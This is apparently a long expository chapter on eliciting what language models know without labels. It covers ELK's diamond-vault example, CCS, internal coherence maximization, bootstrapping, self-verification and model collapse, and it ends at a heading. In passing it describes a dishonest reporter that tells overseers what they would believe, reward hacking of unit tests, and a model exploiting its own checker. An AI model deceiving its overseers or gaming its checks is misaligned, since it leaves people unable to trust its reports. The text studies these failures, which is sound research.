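*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using a vault that contains a diamond. One model, the predictor, receives a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the trick in some form, or it couldn't predict the video. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

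The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and on those cases a direct translator and a human simulator do equally well. They give different answers if a thief uses a picture to hide the theft from the camera. The direct translator reports the theft, which the predictor represents, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the video would think so. If the owners mislabel any cases, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

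CCS avoids those mistaken labels, which was a large part of its appeal. But the model may also represent what a person would believe. If the imagined person's beliefs are coherent, they satisfy the negation rule and any other rule of logic we might add. Logical tests on the answers about a single video therefore can't distinguish the two reporters.

Comparing reports on different videos looks more promising. Suppose a thief follows nearly the same plan in two burglaries, but in one of them the picture in front of the camera tears. The human simulator reports a theft only in that case, so a judge who saw both reports might become suspicious. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its reports consistent across cases too. They suspect that it always could, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth, whereas people also rely on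 assumptions, such as that simple explanations are more likely.

A dishonest reporter might still need more computation than the direct translator. It has to account for every other video that the judge could compare with this one, while the direct translator only has to look up the answer. If so, penalising computation could favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues expect that a dishonest reporter would sometimes need little enough computation to be selected anyway, but they call their argument "very far from watertight" and leave open whether some consistency check would work.

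Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more as the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator's answers depend only on what is visible. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter could earn this reward without telling the owners anything, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many histories that fit the video.

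The remaining hope is to list all the features that behave like beliefs and pick out the model's own. Burns has argued that there should be only a few. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because features for superstitions and for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Even with only two candidates, the choice could be hard. We might look at questions that no human can answer, where a feature for human belief should stay near 0.5 and the model's own might not. But a person watching the vault's camera would see a diamond and be confident that it was there.

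## Choosing the labels a model finds most predictable

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, labels a whole set of questions at once without examining activations. It searches for the labels that a base model could best predict from one another. ICM is more demanding than contrast-consistent search (CCS), because labels that depend on whether a claim mentions the inn would satisfy CCS but would be hard for a model trained on ordinary text to predict.

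The method relies on *few-shot prompting*, which means putting labelled examples before a question. If a base model receives several arithmetic claims labelled "True" or "False", followed by an unlabelled one, it continues the text by labelling the last claim. The probabilities it gives the two labels depend on the examples, so they measure how well a proposed label fits the others.

### Scoring a set of labels

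ICM hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. *Mutual predictability* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its proposed label. ICM multiplies the sum by a constant α, which starts at 50, and subtracts the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other. Two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same math problem as correct, or if one ranks reply A above reply B and the other ranks B above A.

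Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check other programs, and hacking them means passing them without doing the intended task. Statements 1 and 2 must have different labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. To see how ICM chooses among these four, suppose the model gives each hidden label the probability in the second column.

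| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each hidden label | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| False, false, false, false | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −12.3 |

The labels in the second row, the label swap, are as consistent as those in the first and follow a rule that a model could learn. They score worse because the model was trained on a lot of text in which people call true things "true". CCS needed an answer key to determine which of the two labelings was right, but ICM gets that one bit from the model's training text.

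The last row has the best score even though its labels contain two contradictions. With α at 50, these lower the score very little. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly.

### How the search works

Two thousand claims have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM searches step by step instead:

1. Label eight randomly chosen claims at random.
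2. Pick another claim, usually one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label. Sometimes pick a labelled claim again, so that the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in the light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the best score.
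5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.

The temperature *T* starts at 10 and falls slowly, so the search explores at first and becomes stricter later. It accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at the start, but only about 2% after 1,000 steps. Developers can use the finished labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

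Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between starting with none and randomly labeling every claim. Without examples of the task, the model does no better than chance, and with a random label on every claim, the search tends to get stuck. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later steps corrected those labels.

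### Where the supervision comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute improvement without labels to the model's original training, so they regard the whole process as semi-supervised. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model. This is nearly the same as mutual predictability, except that each answer is predicted only from the answers before it, not from all the others.

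In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% never use it. Of that 70%, half put mustard on burgers and half, independently, dip fries in ketchup. Mustard is then the most likely answer for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each. But only 17.5% of people combine mustard and ketchup this way, so mayonnaise on both, at 30%, is the most coherent pair of answers. Choosing the most likely answer to each question separately would miss it.

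ICM's version of the score can behave differently. Suppose only 1% of people used mayonnaise, still on both foods. That pair would have a joint probability of 1%, compared with about 25% for mustard and ketchup. But its mutual predictability would be perfect, because each answer implies the other, while mustard predicts ketchup only half the time. In principle, ICM can therefore score a set of unlikely claims that imply each other higher than a set of likely claims that predict each other less well. Philosophers have had a similar worry about beliefs that support each other, which some regard as circular.

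Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that maximising coherence would lead a model to conspiracy theories. They reply that the training text already makes most such theories improbable. This is a good answer for obscure theories, but a misconception that is common in the training text would already be probable. They also prove that maximising coherence has a better worst-case guarantee on accuracy the closer the pretrained model's probabilities are to the process that generates the correct answers. They caution that the guarantee may be loose, and they haven't compared their method with other ways of regularising a model.

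### The original results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Llama 3.1 base models. The table gives the accuracy each source of labels produced. For CCS, it gives the best accuracy of any layer's probe.

| Accuracy (%) | ICM | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem right? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question right? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
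| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's labels) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | Not reported |

On the blog task, five people's judgements were right only 60% of the time. The pairs of replies come from the Alpaca dataset, where each training label was one person's opinion and each test label was the majority vote of four people.

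Wen and colleagues thought the results seemed too good to be true, so they deleted the correct labels from their files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. To test whether Llama simply performs well even with bad labels, they made sets of labels with as many mistakes as ICM's but in random places, and these worked clearly less well. ICM's mistakes tend to fit the model's own concept of the task, whereas random mistakes make the examples seem to follow no clear rule.

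They then applied the method to Claude 4 Sonnet. Its training examples were too long for many to fit in one prompt, so they used a variant much closer to ordinary self-training. This variant divides the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all the parts but one, and uses that model to relabel the part left out. They trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of replies labelled this way, then used its scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

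A reward model built for Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as highly, on average, as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. The unsupervised assistant did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. But this comparison relies on another reward model's scores, and a false answer can score highly.

The reward models are easier to compare because a benchmark with known answers exists. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reward model trained on ICM's labels slightly outperformed the one trained on 5,000 human labels. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the human labels gave better results on average. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most reward models were close to chance, but the Claude 4 Sonnet one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. The human labels apparently contained information that the model could not get from its own labels.

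### How much simpler methods recover

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. For each simpler method, they measured how much it closed the gap between an unaided model and one given correct labels. For example, if the unaided model scores 50% and correct labels raise this to 70%, a method that reaches 65% closes three-quarters of the gap.

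| Source of labels | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping, with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

From examples with random labels, a model can learn what the questions look like and that it should reply "True" or "False", though not which answers are right. The format seems to be most of what it lacked. On Alpaca, accuracy with one randomly labelled example was within a percentage point of accuracy with a prompt full of correctly labelled ones. Correct labels still helped on GSM8K, where accuracy reached about 68% with them and levelled off at about 61% with random ones.

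*Bootstrapping* is self-training inside a prompt. The model labels one batch of claims without help, then uses those labels as examples for labelling the next batch, and so on. Two rounds gave nearly all the benefit. Bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones, but it never calculates the score that ICM spends most of its time calculating. Fabien Roger, who worked on both papers, added a note to the original announcement of ICM saying he had become more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential.

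The unaided models in the original comparison may also have looked weaker than they were because the prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama tends to produce a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, it continued with a distance from Spain in kilometres. Removing the space improved results slightly for the unaided model and more for the prompts with random labels.

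Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM with the published code and the settings that its developers confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 claims. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak isn't a fair solution, because finding the peak requires the correct answers. The search was also slow, taking hours to label 256 claims on four Nvidia H200 processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

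The 90.9% on TruthfulQA has a more serious problem. According to Wen and colleagues, the consistency rule was that two different answers can't both be true. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in practice used the correct labels, requiring two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were right or both were wrong, and different labels otherwise.

One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The suggested answers include London, Rome and Moscow, and the rule requires the same label for all of them. A model that can identify one as wrong will therefore label the others correctly, even if it has no information about them. The answers also contradict one another, so even a model that can't judge any of them individually can assign a low probability to all of them being true. Nobody has measured how much this leak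 contributes to the 90.9%, but CCS presumably didn't benefit from it when it scored 63.0%.

Whether unsupervised labels work nearly as well as correct ones also depends on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less or, in most cases, not at all, and accuracy in some runs fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM with this much data. Their explanation is that a small set of labels mainly shows a model which of its abilities to use, while a large set can teach it something new.

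The high scores on the original tasks are therefore better evidence of Llama's existing abilities than of ICM's effectiveness. Llama could already do most of what the tasks required, and several simple hints were enough to make it do so.

### When another feature stands out more

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice for the better poem, but the prompt didn't mention the preference. ICM did no better than chance, because its labels reflected the qualities the model generally associates with good poems.

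The model could easily have detected the word "sun", but it failed because the preferred feature lacked *salience*. Salience is how readily a model picks out a feature without being told which one is wanted, and it depends on the model, the data and the wording of the prompt. Truth may well be the most salient feature of a list of arithmetic solutions, but there is no reason to expect that in general. Preferring natural properties, in David Lewis's sense, wouldn't help much either, because a speaker's politics is also a natural property.

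Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which a method could pick up on something other than truth. They tested bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes less compute, along with CCS, other probes and ordinary prompts. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

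Truth was weakened in that test but remained the stronger feature. It was weaker still on a set of political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. These statements were also labeled by political leaning, which was not correlated with accuracy. Every method sorted the statements by political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method still did so when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct.

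A vague prompt can't explain this, because the question was explicit. The same thing happened with comments on news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness. Cluster normalisation, which had removed planted features for CCS in earlier experiments, made no appreciable difference to the professor problem.

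These experiments used a fairly small model. Factual accuracy might be more salient in a stronger one, but so might other things, such as what its users would like to hear. A developer can't tell from a model's size which will happen.

### Rare harmful examples

Some of the most important uses of these methods involve finding rare examples. A developer who wants to detect harmful examples usually has a collection where nearly everything is harmless, and doesn't know exactly what fraction is harmful.

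Probes like CCS, which normalise the "Yes" versions of questions separately from the "No" versions, should have trouble with a collection in which every claim is false. All the "Yes" versions are then false and all the "No" versions are true. Subtracting each group's average removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", as intended, but also the difference between true and false.

The GSM8K results only partly fit this reasoning. Probes that learned only from correct solutions did significantly worse than those given a balanced set. But probes that learned only from incorrect solutions did as well as usual or better, and Canavan and colleagues have no explanation for this.

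To test how well methods detect rare harmful examples, they trained on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% harmless. They scored each method on how well it separated harmful from harmless examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 99% or 100% harmless examples, every method that learned from the unlabelled data alone scored 0.75 or less. Results were poor even with balanced data, partly because length was a salient feature, and often got worse as harmful examples became scarcer.

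A probe trained instead on an easy labelled task scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, because it never used the unbalanced data. It scored only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't seem dependable either.

### Confidence about matters of opinion

A good method should also show when a model has no definite answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. They wanted the method to score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low and opinions in between.

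They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics. Suppose mathematical solutions score 4 or −4 equally often, and opinions score 1 or −1 equally often. The mathematics then accounts for 16/17 of the variation, or 94%. If the opinions also scored 4 or −4, its share would be 50%. The share was below 60% for every unsupervised method, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

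The methods reached this result in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, so its scores differed between the two subjects but didn't reflect confidence. Bootstrapping treated opinions like facts and ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to Canavan and colleagues' summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

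We could have expected something like this from bootstrapping, because every label has to be true or false and each batch must contain equal numbers of both. Political leaning is a convenient way to split opinions in two, and once the examples follow that split, the next batch of labels follows it more closely. This is the same confirmation bias seen in self-training, but these questions have no correct answers that could show something has gone wrong.

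### Two partial remedies

People can often label easy questions even when they can't label hard ones. A model trained on the easy questions may also do well on the hard ones, which researchers call *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Canavan and colleagues combined this with unsupervised learning by training probes to minimise the CCS loss on hard, unlabelled questions and to give the right answers on an easy set of statements that one number is larger than another. The hard questions are meant to show which features are available, and the easy ones are meant to rule out those unrelated to truth.

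They also collected many probes, since one might track truth even if the most prominent one didn't. They used either up to 256 random directions in a model's activations or the directions along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" versions varied most. They combined the probes either by reversing any that disagreed with the rest more than half the time and then counting all of them equally, or by giving more weight to those that did well on the comparisons of numbers.

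Only combinations of the most variable directions favoured factual accuracy over political leaning when the prompt asked for accuracy. But they didn't overcome the influence of toxicity on the news comments, and no method did well on all the datasets. A majority vote among probes can be wrong because many directions can reflect the same salient feature.

A more basic limitation is that labels for easy questions, such as how 51 compares with 38, can't eliminate a probe for what people believe, since people get these questions right. Such labels can eliminate a probe for political leaning, which is no help in comparing the two numbers.

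### Failures that nobody would see

Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Without known answers to test the method on, people may not find out that it doesn't work until something goes badly wrong.

Even a method that works for a while could fail in this way. In the failed attempts to reproduce ICM on Alpaca, the labels were 75% accurate at one stage, but anyone without the answers would have continued until accuracy fell to 46%. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar problem when a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, each time seeing some of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key.

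Researchers also use labels to set up their tests. Canavan and colleagues chose the network layer where CCS was most accurate on ordinary GSM8K problems, and used the correct answers to decide which side of a probe meant "true". This is reasonable when comparing methods, but a developer without labels could not make either choice this way.

A more basic difficulty is that people usually know the answers to a benchmark's questions, so a method that finds the truth gets the same score as one that finds informed opinion. The blog posts are an exception. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on the judges, who were often wrong. ICM's 79.7% on this task is therefore better evidence than its arithmetic results that a method without labels can surpass human judgement. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that an unaided model already scored about 75% and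 that correct labels raised this only to about 78%, so ICM had little left to elicit.

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets with known difficulties, such as their own. This can show that a method is unreliable, but a method that passes may still fail on a difficulty that nobody thought to include. Roger cares most about the case where a model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. A convincing test of that case would need questions that most people get wrong but to which both the researchers and the model know the answer.

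### What a moral judgement could be accurate about

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to questions where it isn't clear what a correct label would be, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, the labels were at least 81% accurate with all four models tested. On ETHICS, another collection, accuracy varied with the kind of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant.

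"Accurate" here means agreeing with the people who labelled the data. Norm Bank is explicitly a description of what its participants thought, not a standard of right and wrong. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain labelled most of the scenarios in ETHICS, which excludes those on which too few of them agreed. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict the shared opinions of particular groups on uncontroversial cases. This is a factual matter and useful to know. It also means that finding a human simulator would be the right result here, although it was the wrong one in the vault example.

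In a third test, models judged whether various groups of people have the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Alizadeh and colleagues counted any denial as a sign of social bias. Base models denied the statements in 12% of cases, chatbots in 10% and ICM in 4%. But some statements were about whether a group *has* a right, and others were about whether it *should have* it. In many places, people accused of crimes can't defend themselves properly, so a model that denies the first kind of statement may be describing the world correctly. All the models denied far fewer statements of the second kind, which fits this interpretation at least as well as it fits bias.

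A more ambitious hope is that a coherent set of moral judgements would be better than the opinions it started from. Qiu and colleagues connect their theory to *reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls's name for the result of adjusting our principles and judgements about cases until they agree. They suggest that people came to recognise slavery as wrong partly because it was inconsistent with the idea of universal human rights.

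Giving up either belief would have removed the inconsistency between accepting slavery and believing in universal rights, and some defenders of slavery did deny that rights are universal. A model that maximises coherence would give up whichever belief fits less well with the rest of its training text, so a model trained only on the writings of a slave-owning society might wrongly reject universal rights. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, this is the same problem as a shared misconception about history. If morality consists in what we would accept after enough reflection, coherence is part of what makes a judgement correct, but it still matters whose judgements the process begins with.

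*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests consistency and validity separately in models that learn by rewarding their own moral arguments. It tests consistency by checking whether a model's verdict stays the same when the options appear in reverse order. Its tests of validity include whether a model simply sides with the person telling the story and whether it can match 709 classical fables to their morals. The training made models more decisive but easier to sway.

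## What further computation and outside checks add

According to a well-known argument, the visitor could keep comparing and reweighting the villagers' sheets for years without learning anything about the buildings that the sheets don't already contain. People often make the same argument about language models that train on their own answers.

### The data-processing argument

The argument depends on *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false and a villager is right 90% of the time, his answer carries 0.53 bits of information about it. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) sets out the argument formally. In outline:

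1. Let *X* be the facts, *D* the learner's data, and *Z* anything the learner produces, such as new parameters or written answers.
2. The learner computes *Z* from *D* alone, perhaps using random numbers that have no connection with *X*.
3. By the data-processing inequality, *Z* then carries no more information about *X* than *D* does: $I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$.
4. Adding *Z* to the data doesn't help either, because $I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D)$.
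5. So a learner that trains on its own outputs learns nothing new about the facts.

Suppose a clerk copies out the villager's answers and miscopies one in ten at random. The copy is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits per claim. A more careful clerk could get closer to 0.53 bits, but nobody who works only from the villager's answers can exceed that.

The inequality is a theorem, so any objection must be to the second step or the last one. The second step fails whenever the system receives other information connected with the facts, such as the result of an experiment. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion* concludes that synthetic data can help only in such cases. That seems too strong, because majority-vote training made models more accurate, at least for a while, with random numbers as the only new input. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction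 Estimators* (2026) accepts the inequality but calls it "not a method-selection theorem", because real learners have limited time, memory and search.

### Conclusions nobody has drawn yet

Suppose the visitor finds a receipt for the church floor. It records 8,633 square tiles, laid in a complete rectangle with more than one row and more than one column. She wants to know how many tiles lie along the shorter side.

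The number on the receipt determines the answer, because 8,633 = 89 × 97 and both factors are prime. In terms of mutual information, she has had all the information she needs since she read the number. In practice, she has to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 89, the twenty-fourth prime. Before doing the divisions, she might reasonably have given 89 a small probability. Afterwards she is certain, even though she has made no new observations.

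The last step of the argument therefore confuses the information in the data with the information the learner can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives other examples, such as mathematicians deriving new results from axioms. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes predictive V-information, a measure that accounts for an observer's limited computing power. Unlike mutual information, it can rise when somebody processes the data.

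However, the calculation is only as accurate as the receipt. If the mason wrote 8,633 but laid another 50 tiles that he didn't charge for, the visitor will be certain of the wrong dimensions.

### Logical induction

The axioms of probability give no guidance on what the visitor should believe before she divides. They require her to be certain of everything that follows logically from what she knows, so she counts as incoherent until she has finished every possible calculation.

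Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for unfinished reasoning in their 2016 paper *Logical Induction*. Their reasoner gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it each day. It receives a growing list of statements that some procedure has proved from chosen axioms. Each probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. If the probability is 0.7, a trader can buy or sell the ticket for 0.7.

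As in the consistency checks on forecasters, incoherent prices let a trader make a guaranteed profit. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, given what the proofs so far allow. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner

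- settles on a final probability for every statement, and these final probabilities are coherent;
- learns to predict theorems before their proofs arrive, so that if an efficient program lists endless provable statements, the probability given to each one when its turn comes approaches 1;
- approaches the right frequency where no efficient method can find a pattern, for instance 10% for the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7.

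They also gave an algorithm that considers more and more traders as the days pass and finds prices at which their combined trades can't make money. It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so the probabilities on any particular day may be poor.

The list of proofs serves as an answer key, because without it no ticket would ever pay out. A machine can derive the list from the axioms without a person marking anything, so logical induction is an example of learning by computation. Such learning has limits. If the axioms leave a statement undecided, its probability settles strictly between 0 and 1, and a reasoner given only arithmetic would never find out which of the village's buildings is oldest.

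### Recognising an answer and producing one

It takes up to 24 divisions to find the sides of the church floor but only one multiplication to check them. If language models are also better at checking answers than at finding them, they could improve by generating many answers and learning from those that pass their own check.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Mind the Gap* with the *generation-verification gap*, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after the verifier filters them minus their accuracy before. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or 46%, of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 16 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

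In tests that drew 128 samples per question from base models, the smallest models had no gap on school mathematics, while larger ones closed more of the distance to perfect accuracy. Two other tasks, trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles, gave odder results with the Qwen-2 models.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
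| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues had expected the trivia result, since checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. The sudoku result is more surprising, because only the largest models benefited even though a finished grid is easy to check in theory. Song and colleagues suggest that checking was hard for smaller models because their training text included few examples of sudoku being checked, though it included many for mathematics.

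In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find a gap for facts. They trained eight models on sentences about 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could generally recognise a fact before they could produce it, and the gap then shrank with more training. Song and colleagues may have missed it because a gap that appears only for half-learned facts would be small in an average over thousands of questions. Rejecting a wrong answer chosen by an experimenter is also probably easier than rejecting one the model generated itself.

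Recognition isn't an independent test of truth, though. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct.

Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers, because its mistakes were harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a similar pattern, and finds that models recognise correct answers more reliably on easier problems. These results suggest that self-checking is weakest for strong models and hard problems, where a developer would most like to use it.

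Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of generating, filtering and retraining. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Single answers improved, but the chance that at least one of many samples was right fell, perhaps because the models filtered out correct answers they rarely gave.

He and colleagues used a model's verdicts on its own answers as the reward in reinforcement learning. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, one answer is 25 + 7 × 3. Two small Qwen3 base models wrote solutions to 4,000 puzzles and judged whether each was correct. Training on these verdicts raised accuracy on new puzzles well above the level reached with a reward for low entropy. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its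 own checking, but they recovered, and the true success rate kept rising the whole time.

The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts He and colleagues tried. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because it depends on arithmetic rather than confidence. But the model did the arithmetic itself, so the experiment is better evidence of what a learner can gain from its own computation. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, because the puzzle states everything needed to check a solution.

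### Training on generated text for generations

Without a check, repeated training on generated data can lose information. Suppose a model learns from 100 letters, one of which mentions that a bridge once flooded. The model then writes 100 new letters, each with a 1% chance of mentioning the flood, and these become the only training data for the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of the new letters mentions the flood, in which case no later model can learn about it. If the process repeats long enough, there is a 99% chance that no letter mentions the flood and a 1% chance that every letter does.

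Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this *model collapse* in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Perplexity on real text was about 34 after training on the real articles, and it rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations trained on generated text. One passage that began with medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

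Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that nobody has to throw the old data away. In a simple regression model, they proved that if each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the error after *n* generations is

$$\text{original error} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

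which never exceeds 1.64 times the original. Their experiments with language models and image generators also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

Keeping the original data therefore stops the error from growing without limit, but in this formula the generated data still raise it above what training on the original data alone would give. Later in 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that in their regression models, enlarging the data set can stop improving the result if even 1% of the training data is synthetic. The two findings are compatible because they define collapse differently. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it means that the error grows without limit over generations, while for Dohmatob and colleagues it means that the error stops shrinking as data are added.

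Neither result applies to generated data that somebody has filtered. Song and colleagues describe a reliable verifier as one of the most effective ways to prevent collapse, which raises the question of where one could come from if not from people.

### Games, programs and proofs

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in a 2018 paper, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It played against itself, using a neural network's estimates to search ahead from each position. The rules determined who had won, and training adjusted the network to predict the winner and the moves that the search had selected. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

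Self-play resembles the visitor's divisions because the rules of chess already determine the best result either player can force from any position. AlphaZero used computation to approximate that result without human games or opinions, but the rules had to be exactly right. The visitor has no such rules for deducing which building came first.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, applies the idea to programming. A language model writes a small program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. For example, if the program squares a number and adds 1, and the output is 145, the model could give 12 or −12 as the input, and running the program would confirm either answer. The model also earns a reward for inventing problems that it solves only some of the time, which keeps them from becoming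 too easy or impossible. The method needs no problems or solutions written by humans, as He and colleagues point out.

They argue that such checks can support much longer training than votes or confidence can, because a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. This holds for exact checks but not for partial ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that any verifier can serve as a generator if we propose candidates until one passes. Suppose one candidate program in 10,000 is correct, and the tests accept every correct program but also one wrong program in 1,000. Only about 9% of the programs that pass are then correct. That is much better than 0.01%, but training on them would mostly reward wrong programs that pass the tests.

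Proof checkers come closest to an exact check on difficult questions. The best known is Lean, introduced in 2013. Mathematicians rewrite a proof as code, and Lean checks it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this is appealing because no mathematician can personally check every result their work relies on.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

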